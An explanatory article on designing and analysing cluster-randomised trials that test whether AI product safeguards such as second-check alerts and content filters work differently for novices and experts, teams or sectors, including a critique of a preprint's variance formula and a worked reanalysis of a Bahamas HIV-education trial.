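# Testing whether AI safety measures work differently across user groups in cluster-randomised trials

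## Cluster-randomised trials and differential effects

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups of people, such as schools, clinics or companies, rather than individuals, to a treatment or control condition. A provider that sells an AI product to other organisations can use this design to test a safeguard by switching it on for a random half of its client organisations, leaving it off for the other half and comparing the outcomes. The comparison gives the safeguard's average effect. But the provider may also want to know whether the safeguard helps novices as much as experts. The average effect is not enough to determine this, because a safeguard that helps novices a lot and experts not at all can have the same average effect as one that helps everybody a moderate amount.

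A safeguard is any change to an AI product, or to how people use it, that is meant to prevent harm. Examples include content filters, warnings beside doubtful answers, second-check alerts that hold back an output until somebody has verified it, limits on what a user may ask the tool to do, and training courses. Slack, the workplace messaging service, combines several safeguards for its own AI features, including URL filtering against phishing, safety instructions in the prompt and an adjustable content filter.

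Safety measures may affect some user groups more than others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, names AI literacy and subject expertise as the strongest expected moderators of AI's effects on people. (A moderator, which trial statisticians also call an effect modifier, is the characteristic that defines the subgroups.) That expectation concerns access to AI, not safeguards, but it probably applies to safeguards too, since a novice may learn from a warning what an expert already knew. The kind of work also matters, because a filter that protects a marketing team may get in an investigator's way. Microsoft lets administrators of 365 Copilot Chat allow selected staff to turn off the harmful-content filter, and lists investigation, law enforcement, legal review and social work as suitable cases.

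### A trial with 40 organisations

A hypothetical provider has 40 client organisations. It randomly assigns 20 to receive a second-check alert and 20 to receive none. Each organisation has six teams of 20 users, so there are 120 users per organisation, 2,400 per arm and 4,800 in total. The outcome is the percentage of faulty AI outputs that a user accepts uncorrected over three months, so lower is better. Before randomising, the provider defines a pair of subgroups at every level.

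| Level | Number | Effect modifier | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 4,800 | Experience with AI tools | Novices and experts, half of all users each |
| Team | 240 | Function | Technical and client-facing, three of each per organisation |
| Organisation | 40 | Sector | Regulated and unregulated, 20 of each |

Novices make up half the users overall, though not half of every team. The trial is of ordinary size for a cluster trial. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials* reviewed 86 trials in the UK and found a median of 44 randomised clusters, with the middle half of trials between 25 and 74. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* cites a median of 21 in a random sample of 300 published trials.

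### Why randomise organisations and not users?

A provider that can randomise users individually usually should. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises researchers to randomise clusters only when they must, and then at the lowest level that will work. In trials of workplace AI, though, there is often reason to randomise at a higher level.

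The simplest reason to randomise clusters is that many safeguards are set for a whole workplace. In Slack, owners and administrators set the content filter to "Maximum", "Default" or "None" for the workspace or, on the larger plans, for the organisation, so a trial cannot randomise individual users. In Copilot Chat, an administrator can apply the filter policy to a chosen group, so a trial could in principle randomise units smaller than the organisation. Microsoft also keeps some protections permanently on, such as the defence against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the AI reads). A customer could not run a trial of those at any level, because there would be no control arm.

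Colleagues also work together, so they may need the same version of a product. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* gives the example of a chat feature that only some members of a group can start, which is likely to confuse everyone. A "tenant" here is a set of users who need a consistent experience of the product, typically one organisation. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* adds that an administrator may insist on a uniform product as a matter of policy. A sales contract could also require one.

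A safeguard can also affect people who were not assigned to it, which is called spillover or, often in medical trials, contamination. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised studies of how AI affects human performance. These practitioners saw the greatest risk in close groups such as classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally swap information. One contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients probably cannot get the drug. Spillover can run in both directions between users with and without a safeguard. A user without an alert may inherit a document that a colleague has already cleaned up in response to one, and a user whose filter blocks a request can ask a colleague whose filter is off.

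Assigning whole organisations creates a risk of bias when people are recruited after the draw, which Hemming and Taljaard consider worse than spillover. Spillover that passes the benefit to control users shrinks the estimated effect, so the analyst at least knows the direction of the error. Bias from late recruitment can raise or lower the estimate. For example, an organisation that knew it would get the alert might leave out its busiest experts to spare them the interruptions, and the experts in the two arms would no longer be comparable. The provider in the example avoids this by fixing the list of users and their subgroup labels before it draws the 20 organisations.

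### Clustering and the design effect

Users belong to teams and teams to organisations, a structure that statisticians call nesting. People in the same organisation tend to have similar outcomes because, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains, they may share characteristics or face the same outside influences. For example, they may have the same manager, induction course and kind of client. The outcome ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar outcomes are within an organisation, and a simple model defines it exactly.

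Moerbeek and van Schie (2016), in *How large are the consequences of covariate imbalance in cluster randomized trials*, write out the model for an imagined smoking-prevention trial in schools. With organisations in place of schools, and without their extra covariate, the outcome of user i in organisation j is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if organisation j has the safeguard and 0 if not. The average outcome without the safeguard is β₀, and β₁ is the average effect of the safeguard. The term uⱼ is the difference between organisation j's average and the average of its arm, and eᵢⱼ is the difference between user i's outcome and organisation j's average. Both β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects, meaning single unknown numbers that apply to every organisation. The term uⱼ is a random effect, meaning that the analyst treats the 40 values of u as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero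 and estimates its variance, σᵤ², instead of 40 separate numbers. Statisticians call uⱼ a random intercept because it moves an organisation's whole average up or down. Including teams in the model would add a second random intercept of the same kind, which the arithmetic below leaves out.

The analyst cannot estimate β₁ if each organisation has its own fixed coefficient. The safeguard never varies within an organisation, so 40 free coefficients would account for every difference between organisations, including any difference the safeguard made. With a random intercept, the analyst estimates how much organisations ordinarily differ and judges the gap between the arms against that.

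If σₑ² is the variance of e, the outcome ICC is the organisations' share of the total variance:

ICC = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²)

Moerbeek and van Schie used intraclass correlations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in their simulations as a plausible range. Low values are more common in large clusters such as hospitals, and high values in small clusters such as households.

The cost of clustering follows in two steps. The average of m users in one organisation has variance σᵤ² + σₑ²/m, because averaging over more users wears down the individual differences but leaves uⱼ untouched. If the same m users had nothing in common, the variance of their average would be (σᵤ² + σₑ²)/m. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate:

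Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The 40-organisation trial has m = 120 users per organisation. With an outcome ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.05 = 6.95, so the 4,800 users provide about as much information on the average effect as 691 unrelated people. Even an ICC of 0.01 reduces the figure to roughly 2,190. An analyst who overlooked the clustering at an ICC of 0.05 would report a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) too small by a factor of √6.95, or about 2.6. A safeguard with no effect would then appear statistically significant at the 5% level about 46% of the time.

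Adding users to each organisation provides little extra information. If every organisation had 240 users, the design effect would rise to 12.95, and each organisation would provide as much information as 18.5 unrelated users instead of 17.3. Doubling the number of organisations would double the information. Unequal organisation sizes increase the design effect. The UK review gives it as 1 + [(CV² + 1)m − 1] × ICC, where m is now the average size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. With a CV of 1, the 4,800 users are equivalent to about 370 unrelated users.

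The same problem occurs in real software products. Microsoft gives the example of 500,000 users in tenants of about 100, which leaves only 5,000 units to randomise. In tests on the company's own products, the smallest detectable effect was at least ten times as large when tenants were randomised as when users were. A tenfold loss corresponds to a design effect of about 100, because the detectable effect grows with the square root of the variance. The Microsoft team describes a long tail of very large tenants, which would help explain so high a figure. The team advises randomising tenants only when necessary.

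If the provider randomised individual users instead, and a fifth of the control users picked up the alert's full benefit from colleagues, the measured effect would be 80% of the true one. The trial would then need about 1.6 times as many users (1/0.8²) to detect it, far less than the 6.95 times needed when randomising organisations. Hemming and Taljaard note that the comparison often comes out this way. The estimate would still be too low unless the provider could measure how much of the benefit each control user had picked up. Even so, mild spillover is a weak reason to randomise whole organisations. A much stronger reason is that the setting being tested exists only at the organisation level.

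When there are few units, randomisation can also leave the arms unbalanced by chance. Moerbeek and van Schie consider a trial in which half the schools are of one type. At the 95th percentile of possible draws, that type makes up 56% of the intervention arm when there are 200 schools, but 70% when there are 20. With 40 organisations, 20 of them regulated, simple randomisation has about an 11% chance of putting 13 or more of the regulated ones in the same arm. If regulated organisations are more careful to begin with, this imbalance would make the alert look better or worse than it is. The provider therefore randomises separately within each sector, so that each arm has ten regulated and ten unregulated organisations. Hemming and Taljaard recommend that the analysis then adjust for any characteristic balanced in the randomisation, and that trials with fewer than about 40 clusters, a threshold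 this trial just meets, apply a small-sample correction.

### A difference of differences

Suppose the trial ends with these averages, all of them made up.

| Faulty outputs accepted | Safeguard off | Safeguard on | Effect (on minus off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Experts | 18% | 14% | −4 points |
| Novices minus experts | 12 points | 6 points | −6 points |

The differential effect, written δ, is the treatment effect in one subgroup minus the effect in the other:

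δ = (20 − 30) − (14 − 18) = −6 percentage points

The alert reduces bad acceptances by six points more among novices than among experts. The bottom row shows the same difference as a change in the gap between the groups, with novices doing worse than experts by 12 points without the alert and by 6 points with it. Both descriptions are correct, so statisticians use the neutral name "treatment-by-subgroup interaction". The average effect across all users, half of them novices, is −7 points, and it would be the same if both groups had improved by seven points.

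A δ of zero means that the two effects are equal, whether both are large or both are zero. A δ well away from zero does not show that inexperience causes the difference, because the trial randomised which organisations got the alert, not who was a novice. Novices may be younger, do simpler tasks or sit mostly in client-facing teams, and any of these could make the alert more useful to them. This may not matter much to a provider deciding where to switch the alert on, but it matters a good deal to one that hopes to get the same result by training people.

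### Why comparing significance is not a test

Estimates come with error, so the provider needs to test whether a δ of −6 could be due to chance. Testing the alert separately among novices and experts doesn't do this. Each of those results counts as significant if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the alert had no effect) is below 0.05. If the result is significant among novices but not among experts, the provider still can't conclude that the alert works only for novices.

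The statistician Andrew Gelman explained what is wrong with this in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. If two independent estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10, the first is clearly significant (p = 0.012) and the second is clearly not. But their difference of 15 is barely larger than its own standard error, √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily have produced it.

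The two effects can be nearly identical even when only one is statistically significant. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives a hypothetical blood-pressure trial with 500 patients aged 50 or over and 260 younger ones. The drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.73 in the older group and by 0.71 in the younger. Only the older group's result is significant, because the younger group is smaller and its estimate is less precise. Someone who looked only at which results were significant would withhold the drug from the younger patients, for whom it worked, if anything, slightly better. A test of the difference between the two effects gives a p-value of 0.89.

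Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, works out how often a trial should find a significant effect in only one of two equal-sized subgroups when the treatment has exactly the same effect in both. If the whole trial has 80% power, it has an 80% chance of a significant result when the effect is as large as its designers assumed. The expected estimate is then about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Each subgroup has only half the sample, so its expected estimate is 2.8/√2, or about 2.0, standard errors from zero. This is almost exactly the significance threshold of 1.96, so each subgroup has roughly an even chance of a significant result. The four possible outcomes (both significant, neither, only the first, or only the second) are therefore about equally likely, and about half of such trials will show an effect in only one subgroup even though the true effects are the same.

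Researchers regularly conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a game of trust (p = 0.04) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, without testing whether the two effects differed. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting standard for randomised trials, cites a survey of 50 trial reports. Of these, 35 included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those 35 used a test of interaction. CONSORT recommends reporting the estimated difference between subgroup effects with its confidence interval, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI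 Evaluation* recommends interaction terms instead of separate tests by subgroup.

In a cluster-randomised trial the shortcut can also fail in the opposite direction. Gelman's sum, √(10² + 10²), assumes that the two estimates are independent, which is reasonable for regulated and unregulated organisations because they have no users in common. Novices and experts, however, work in the same 40 organisations. If the control arm happens to contain some unusually careless organisations, the alert will look too good for both groups, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes most of that shared error. Suppose the effects are −10 and −4 points, as in the table, each with a standard error of 6. Neither is significant. If the estimates are treated as independent, their difference of −6 has a standard error of 8.5, which is larger than the difference itself. But if their errors have a correlation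 of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(36 + 36 − 2 × 0.9 × 36), or about 2.7, and −6 is more than twice that. A provider who tested each subgroup separately would find no significant effect in either and miss fair evidence that the effects differ.

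## A mixed-effects test for subgroups at different levels

Novices and experts in the same organisation share part of their error, so a test of δ must remove the shared part. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, which has both fixed and random effects. Education researchers already use such models at every level of the hierarchy. *Empirical Estimates of Moderator Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials*, a conference paper from April 2026, used data from five large evaluations to estimate 552 differences in effect between kinds of pupil, classroom and school. Some of the differences were moderate to large, particularly those by race and sex.

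*Subgroup analysis in multi level hierarchical cluster randomized trials* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test of δ for three-level trials randomised at the top level, like the 40-organisation trial. The subgroups can be kinds of user or kinds of team. The formulas are short enough to check by hand, and the variance formula for subgroups of users is wrong.

### Subgroups of users

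For subgroups of users, the model for one user's outcome Y is

Y = β₀ + τL + ξX + δLX + uₒ + uₜ + uₛ + e

Here L is 1 for a novice and 0 for an expert, and X is 1 if the user's organisation has the safeguard and 0 if not. The four Greek letters are fixed effects. β₀ is the average outcome for experts without the safeguard, τ is the gap between novices and experts without it, and ξ is the safeguard's effect on experts. δ is the safeguard's extra effect on novices, because the product LX is 1 only for a novice who has the safeguard. In the made-up results for the second-check alert, β₀ is 18%, τ is 12 points, ξ is −4 points and δ is −6 points. Adding all four gives 20%, the rate for novices with the alert.

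The other terms are random, and the model treats them as independent of one another:

- uₒ, with variance σₒ², is the organisation's random intercept.
- uₜ, with variance σₜ², is the team's random intercept.
- uₛ, with variance σₛ², moves only the novices or only the experts in one team, so each team has two values of it.
- e, with variance σₑ², is whatever remains for the individual user.

The term uₛ is a subgroup random effect, which lets the gap between novices and experts vary between teams for reasons unrelated to the alert. For example, one team may pair every novice with a mentor, while another leaves novices to work alone.

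Chakraborty and colleagues assume a balanced trial, with N₃ organisations in each arm, N₂ teams in each organisation, and n novices and n experts in each team. Under those conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate of δ (the value that makes the observed data most probable) is simply the observed difference of differences, written δ̂. Its variance follows from looking at one team. Subtracting the experts' average from the novices' average cancels uₒ and uₜ, since both groups have the same values of them. What remains is the difference between two values of uₛ, with variance 2σₛ², and the difference between two averages of n individual deviations, with variance 2σₑ²/n. Averaging the gap over N₂ teams and N₃ organisations divides the variance by N₂N₃. Subtracting one arm's average gap from the other's then doubles it, so

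Var(δ̂) = 4(σₑ² + nσₛ²) / (N₃N₂n)

Neither σₒ² nor σₜ² appears, so general differences between organisations or teams cost the comparison no precision.

### Subgroups of teams

For technical and client-facing teams, the equation has the same terms, but L now describes a team and the random effects are structured differently. Within an organisation, the technical teams share one value of uₛ and the client-facing teams share another. For instance, a strict head of engineering could make every technical team in one company more careful. Each team also has its own uₜ, which no longer cancels when the subgroups are compared, because a team belongs to only one subgroup.

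Let each organisation have q teams of each kind, with N₁ users in every team. The gap between the two kinds of team in one organisation has variance 2(σₛ² + σₜ²/q + σₑ²/(qN₁)). Dividing by N₃ and doubling, as before, gives the formula that Chakraborty and colleagues derive:

Var(δ̂) = 4(σₑ² + N₁σₜ² + qN₁σₛ²) / (N₃qN₁)

Adding users to each team shrinks only the part from σₑ². Adding teams shrinks the parts from σₑ² and σₜ². Only adding organisations shrinks the part from σₛ².

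### Subgroups of organisations

Chakraborty and colleagues do not cover subgroups of organisations, such as regulated and unregulated ones, but their model without subgroups is easy to extend. The outcome becomes

Y = β₀ + τL + ξX + δLX + uₒ + uₜ + e

where L is 1 for everybody in a regulated organisation. There is no uₛ, because an organisation belongs to only one sector and anything peculiar to it is already part of uₒ. Nothing cancels either. The average outcome of one organisation has variance σₒ² + σₜ²/N₂ + σₑ²/(N₂N₁), and δ̂ compares four separate groups of organisations: regulated and unregulated, with and without the safeguard. If each group has N₃/2 organisations, then

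Var(δ̂) = (8/N₃) × (σₒ² + σₜ²/N₂ + σₑ²/(N₂N₁))

The test therefore compares organisation averages, with ten in each group in the 40-organisation trial. The number of users hardly matters once each organisation's average is reasonably precise.

In *Designing three-level cluster randomized trials to assess treatment effect heterogeneity*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived design formulas for effect modifiers at the level of participants, subclusters and clusters, with randomisation at any of those levels. This work is an exception to Chakraborty and colleagues' description of previous methods as limited to two-level trials or to subgroups of participants.

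A numerical example shows how much harder the test becomes when subgroups are defined higher in the hierarchy. Suppose that users' acceptance rates for faulty outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. Individual differences account for 320 of this and organisations for 40. The other 40 is split equally between uₜ and uₛ, except in the comparison of sectors, where it all goes to uₜ. For simplicity, every team has ten novices and ten experts.

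| Subgroups in the 40-organisation trial | Variance of δ̂ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Novices and experts | 4(320 + 10 × 20) / 1,200 = 1.7 | 1.3 points |
| Technical and client-facing teams | 4(320 + 20 × 20 + 60 × 20) / 1,200 = 6.4 | 2.5 points |
| Regulated and unregulated organisations | (8/20) × (40 + 40/6 + 320/120) = 19.7 | 4.4 points |

A δ of −6 points would be 4.6 standard errors from zero for the difference between novices and experts, 2.4 for the two kinds of team and only 1.4 for the two sectors. The same trial could therefore give a clear result for novices but an inconclusive one for regulated organisations.

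### Estimating the variances and testing δ

In a real trial, the variances are unknown, so the analyst estimates them from the same data. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the maximum likelihood estimates have explicit formulas when the trial is balanced. The method starts with individual users and works upwards, comparing the variation at each level with the variation that the levels below would produce alone.

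For novices and experts, the method first estimates σₑ² from how far users lie from the average of their own subgroup in their own team. The analyst then calculates the gap between novices and experts in each team and measures how much it varies between teams in the same arm. In theory the variance of that gap is 2(σₛ² + σₑ²/n), which is 2(20 + 32) = 104 with the numbers above. Half of this is 52, and subtracting the 32 due to individual differences leaves 20, the correct value of σₛ². If chance makes the observed variation smaller than individual differences alone would produce, the estimate of σₛ² is negative. Chakraborty and colleagues then replace it with zero, which amounts to dropping the term from the model.

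Putting the estimates into the formula for Var(δ̂) and taking the square root gives the standard error. The test statistic is

z = δ̂ / standard error

and the test rejects δ = 0 at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The justification is asymptotic, meaning that z follows a standard normal distribution ever more closely as the numbers at all three levels grow. A product trial may have plenty of users, but its number of organisations is often small, and the approximation suffers accordingly.

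The explicit formulas also require equal numbers in every subgroup of every team or organisation. Few workplaces will meet this requirement, but statistical software can still fit the same model to unequal groups by searching for the maximum likelihood numerically instead of using the formulas.

### The wrong variance for user subgroups

For subgroups of users, the variance that Chakraborty and colleagues print is not the one derived above. It has an extra factor of N₂:

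Var(δ̂) = 4(σₑ² + nN₂σₛ²) / (N₃N₂n)

This would be correct if all the novices in an organisation shared one value of uₛ and all its experts shared another. Averaging over teams would not reduce the variation in uₛ, because every team would have the same pair of values. But in the model as written, each team has its own pair, and the simulation draws a new pair for every team.

The mistake first appears in the list of covariances, which gives two novices in different teams of the same organisation a covariance of σₒ² + σₛ². Under the model, it should be σₒ². The preprint includes proofs for subgroups of teams but omits those for subgroups of users on the grounds that they are similar. A single uₛ for each subgroup in each organisation is correct for subgroups of teams, so the error may have come from treating subgroups of users the same way. *Subgroup analysis in multi level hierarchical cluster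 randomized trials* has had only one version, posted in November 2024, and there seems to be no corrected journal version.

Chakraborty and colleagues show the effect of the error by simulating 1,000 trials for each combination of sample sizes, with a total outcome variance of 1 and a true δ of 0, 0.5 or 1. In setting I, the variances are 0.1 for organisations, 0.05 for teams, 0.05 for subgroups and 0.8 for individuals. Setting II has less clustering, with variances of 0.05, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.9 in the same order.

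The smallest trial had five organisations per arm, six teams in each, and 15 users of each kind per team. In setting I, the printed formula gives

√[4(0.8 + 15 × 6 × 0.05) / 450] = 0.217

and the formula that matches the simulation gives

√[4(0.8 + 15 × 0.05) / 450] = 0.117

The test therefore used a standard error nearly twice as large as it should have been. An estimate had to be at least 1.96 × 0.217 = 0.425 from zero to count as significant, or 3.6 true standard errors. If δ is zero, about three trials in 10,000 would produce an estimate that far from zero.

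| Five organisations per arm, six teams, n = 15 | Setting I | Setting II |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from the printed formula | 0.217 | 0.167 |
| Standard error that matches the simulation | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Type I error rate expected with the printed formula | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Type I error rate in the simulation | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Power for δ = 0.5 expected with the printed formula | 74% | 95% |
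| Power for δ = 0.5 in the simulation | 75.6% | 94.1% |
| Power for δ = 0.5 with the matching standard error | 98.9% | 99.7% |

The expected power is close to the simulated power in both settings. The simulated type I error rates are a little higher than expected because the calculation treats the variances as known, while the test estimates them. In setting II, the estimate of σₛ² should be zero or negative in about 6% of trials. In those trials, the test uses a standard error of about 0.09, which is slightly too small, and wrongly rejects δ = 0 about one time in ten. These trials account for much of the 1.5%.

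A correct test at the 5% level should be wrong about 5% of the time when δ is zero, whatever the size of the trial. Across all the simulations with subgroups of users, the type I error rate was between 0 and 1.5%, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as falling further as the samples grow. They present this as a success because every rate is below 5%, but a rate that falls towards zero means the test is discarding information. With large n, the printed standard error is too big by a factor approaching √N₂, so adding teams makes the problem worse.

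The mistake carries over to the preprint's sample-size formula. For five organisations per arm in setting I, the formula implies that no number of users could give 80% power to detect a δ of 0.5. But the simulated power was 80.7% with 25 users of each kind per team, even though the standard error was too large.

Deleting the extra N₂ is sometimes wrong, because some differences between novices and experts are common to a whole organisation. A company might give all its novices the same induction course. In the 40-organisation trial, the standard error would be 2.3 points if all teams shared uₛ and 1.3 if each team had its own. An analyst who used 1.3 when 2.3 was correct would get too many false positives. *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* examines this problem for mixed-effects models in general.

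The provider can avoid choosing between the two kinds of subgroup random effect by including both. A simpler method is to calculate the gap between novices and experts in each organisation, then use an ordinary two-sample t-test to compare the gaps in the 20 organisations with the alert and the 20 without it. The variation among these gaps includes everything that makes them differ between organisations, so the analyst need not know whether it arises in teams or in the whole company. In the smallest simulated trial, this test would keep the type I error rate at 5% and have about 96% power in setting I.

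### Simulations for team subgroups

For subgroups of teams, the printed variance is correct, but the test rejects a true δ of zero too often, rather than too rarely, when there are few organisations. Chakraborty and colleagues ran six sets of 1,000 trials at each number of organisations, using the same total variance of 1.

| Organisations per arm | Simulated type I error rates | Rate expected from theory |
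|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% to 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 6.2% to 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 4.9% to 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 60 | 3.6% to 5.1% | 5.4% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the false-positive rates as controlled at 5%, but add that subgroups of teams need larger samples for this. With 1,000 trials, chance error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain rates near 8%.

The right-hand column comes from putting the estimated variances into the formula for Var(δ̂). Everything cancels except the variation across organisations in the gap between the two kinds of team. The z test is therefore a two-sample t-test on those gaps, with two shortcuts. It divides the sum of squared deviations in each arm by N₃ instead of N₃ − 1, which makes the estimated variance 10% too small on average with ten organisations per arm. It also uses the normal cut-off of 1.96 instead of 2.10,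 the cut-off for a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. (The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimated variance, here 20 gaps minus the two arm averages.) Together, the shortcuts raise the error rate to 7.9%.

The preprint's formula for σₑ² in the team model is also wrong, because it uses the spread of team averages instead of the spread of users within teams. The resulting estimate is useless by itself, but the same cancellation removes it from the standard error unless a negative variance has to be replaced with zero.

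The provider can correct both shortcuts without extra data. In the 40-organisation trial, dividing by 19 and using a cut-off of 2.02 would reduce the error rate from about 6.4% to 5%.

In setting I, the simulated power for teams was about 92% for a δ of 0.5 with ten organisations per arm. But each simulated organisation had 30 teams, five times as many as in the 40-organisation trial. Doubling the users per team from 20 to 40 raised the power only from 92.5% to 92.8%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty already came from σₛ², which adding users does not reduce.

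### The Bahamas HIV-prevention trial

Chakraborty and colleagues applied their models to a school trial of HIV education in the Bahamas, where pupils, classes and schools correspond to users, teams and organisations. *A quarter-century of HIV prevention intervention efforts among children and adolescents* (Stanton and Li, 2014) describes the original trial, which randomised 15 of the 26 government elementary schools on the island of New Providence, with 1,360 pupils, to three arms of five schools each. One arm received ten classroom sessions on decision-making and sexual health, and a video-based session for parents and children. Another received the same classroom sessions and a careers session for parents. The control arm received the careers session and ten lessons on wetland conservation, which the Ministry of Education had requested so that control pupils would also get something useful.

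The subgroup analysis excludes the middle arm, leaving ten schools and 933 pupils. These appear to be the same pupils that Dinaj-Koci, Brathwaite and colleagues (2012) studied in *When Things Are Not as They Appear*, with 436 in the intervention schools and 497 in the control schools. The outcome is condom-use self-efficacy, a pupil's confidence in being able to obtain and use condoms, averaged over six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted for each pupil's score before the programme. They compared boys with girls and, separately, large classes with small ones, divided at 25 pupils, the most common class size.

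| Estimate (standard error) | Boys compared with girls | Large classes compared with small |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the reference subgroup | 0.314 (0.105), girls | 0.507 (0.091), small classes |
| Gap between subgroups without the programme | 0.484 (0.095) | 0.171 (0.092) |
| Differential effect δ | 0.045 (0.138) | −0.341 (0.141) |

The labels in the gender column are based on the assumption that the analysis coded boys as 1, which fits boys' higher scores in every survey of the trial.

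Several of the printed p-values do not match these figures. The effect among girls is 3.00 standard errors from zero, and the preprint gives a p-value below 0.0001. The correct value is about 0.003 in a very large sample and 0.017 with the eight degrees of freedom that come from having ten schools in two arms. In the class-size analysis, the p-value of 0.12 for the gap without the programme implies about five degrees of freedom, while the 0.016 for δ implies about 900, which is close to the number of pupils, as if each had been randomised separately. The estimates and standard errors are therefore a better guide than the p-values.

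For gender, δ is a third of its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval with eight degrees of freedom runs from −0.27 to 0.36. Since the effect among girls was 0.31, the data are compatible with almost no effect among boys and with an effect twice as large as the girls'. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the effect may not differ by gender, but a trial with ten schools could not have ruled out a substantial difference.

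The averages in Dinaj-Koci and colleagues are some evidence that the true difference is small. They surveyed the pupils five times between six months and three years after the programme. Each time, the difference between intervention and control schools was slightly larger among boys, by 0.04 to 0.16 points. The five results are not independent, because the surveys measured the same children, but they agree well with the estimate of 0.045.

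The programme raised self-efficacy by 0.51 points in small classes and by 0.17 in large ones. The difference, −0.34, is 2.41 standard errors from zero. With eight degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.043 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to −0.01. With the five degrees of freedom that the same table implies for the main effect of class size, the p-value would be about 0.06 and the interval would include zero. The choice of degrees of freedom matters because the schools had only three to five classes each, 42 in all. The balanced formulas do not apply exactly, because a school with an odd number of classes cannot have equal numbers of large and small ones. Some schools may have had only one kind.

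It is unclear how Chakraborty and colleagues could report no missing data among the 933 pupils. An analysis that adjusts for earlier scores must use a later survey as its outcome, and according to Dinaj-Koci and colleagues, no later survey reached more than 884 of the pupils, and the last reached 752.

Randomising so few schools left other imbalances. Dinaj-Koci and colleagues found that 53% of pupils in the intervention schools were boys, against 46% in the control schools, and that the intervention schools had weaker results in a national English test. The difference in the share of boys could hardly explain the class-size result. Boys scored about 0.48 points higher than girls, so their share would have to shift by about 70 percentage points to produce a difference of 0.34. Differences between the schools are harder to rule out as an explanation. For example, if large classes were concentrated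 in the weaker intervention schools, a school's other problems could look like an effect of class size. Even a reliable estimate of δ would not show that splitting the large classes would help, because the trial did not randomise class size.

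## False positives in subgroup tests

Some companies support their novices better than others do, so the gap between novices and experts varies across companies even without a safeguard. Randomisation may by chance put more of the supportive companies in the safeguard arm. The second-check alert would then appear to help novices more than experts even if it helped both equally. A valid test of δ has to account for this chance imbalance. If a mixed-effects model includes only a random intercept for each company, it ignores the variation in the gap, and its false positive rate can be several times the intended 5%.

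### Why a random intercept is not enough

The reason is easiest to see with teams left out, and with n novices and n experts in every organisation. Let u₁ⱼ be the amount by which organisation j's novices differ, as a group, from the average for novices in their arm, and let u₀ⱼ be the same for its experts. The observed gap between novices and experts in organisation j has variance

Var(gapⱼ) = ω² + 2σₑ²/n, where ω² = Var(u₁ⱼ) + Var(u₀ⱼ) − 2Cov(u₁ⱼ, u₀ⱼ)

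Here ω² is the real variation in the gap from one organisation to another, and 2σₑ²/n is the chance error that comes from individual users. A random intercept moves novices and experts by the same amount. In a model with nothing else, u₁ⱼ equals u₀ⱼ, ω² is zero, and the variance of the gap is only 2σₑ²/n. Since δ̂ is the average gap in one arm minus the average gap in the other, its true variance is larger than the reported variance by a factor of about

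1 + nω² / (2σₑ²)

Recruiting more organisations does not reduce the false-positive rate, because the number of organisations does not appear in this factor. Adding users to each organisation raises the rate. The outcome ICC is a poor guide to the problem, because organisations can differ greatly in how careful they are overall and still have the same gap between novices and experts.

In the 40-organisation trial, n is 60. With the variances from the earlier example (320 for individuals and 20 for the subgroup random effect), ω² is 40 if all the teams in an organisation share the same gap. The factor is then 1 + 60 × 40/640 = 4.75. The random-intercept model would give a standard error of about 1.0 points instead of the correct 2.3, and the false-positive rate would be more than a third. If the gap varied only from team to team, the rate would be about 12%.

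Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated this situation for psychology experiments with 24 units. One factor differed between units and the other within them, as the safeguard and the user's experience do here. With 4, 8 and 16 observations per unit in each condition, the random-intercept model had false-positive rates of 17.0%, 26.7% and 39.5%. Adding a random slope for the within-unit factor, equivalent to a subgroup random effect, reduced all three to about 6%.

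The model needs the random slope that matches the interaction being tested. Barr also tested a three-way interaction, such as whether the alert's extra benefit for novices depends on task difficulty. With 16 observations, a model with separate slopes for experience and difficulty, but none for their combination, had a false-positive rate of 24.1%. The model with no slopes at all had a slightly lower rate, 19.7%.

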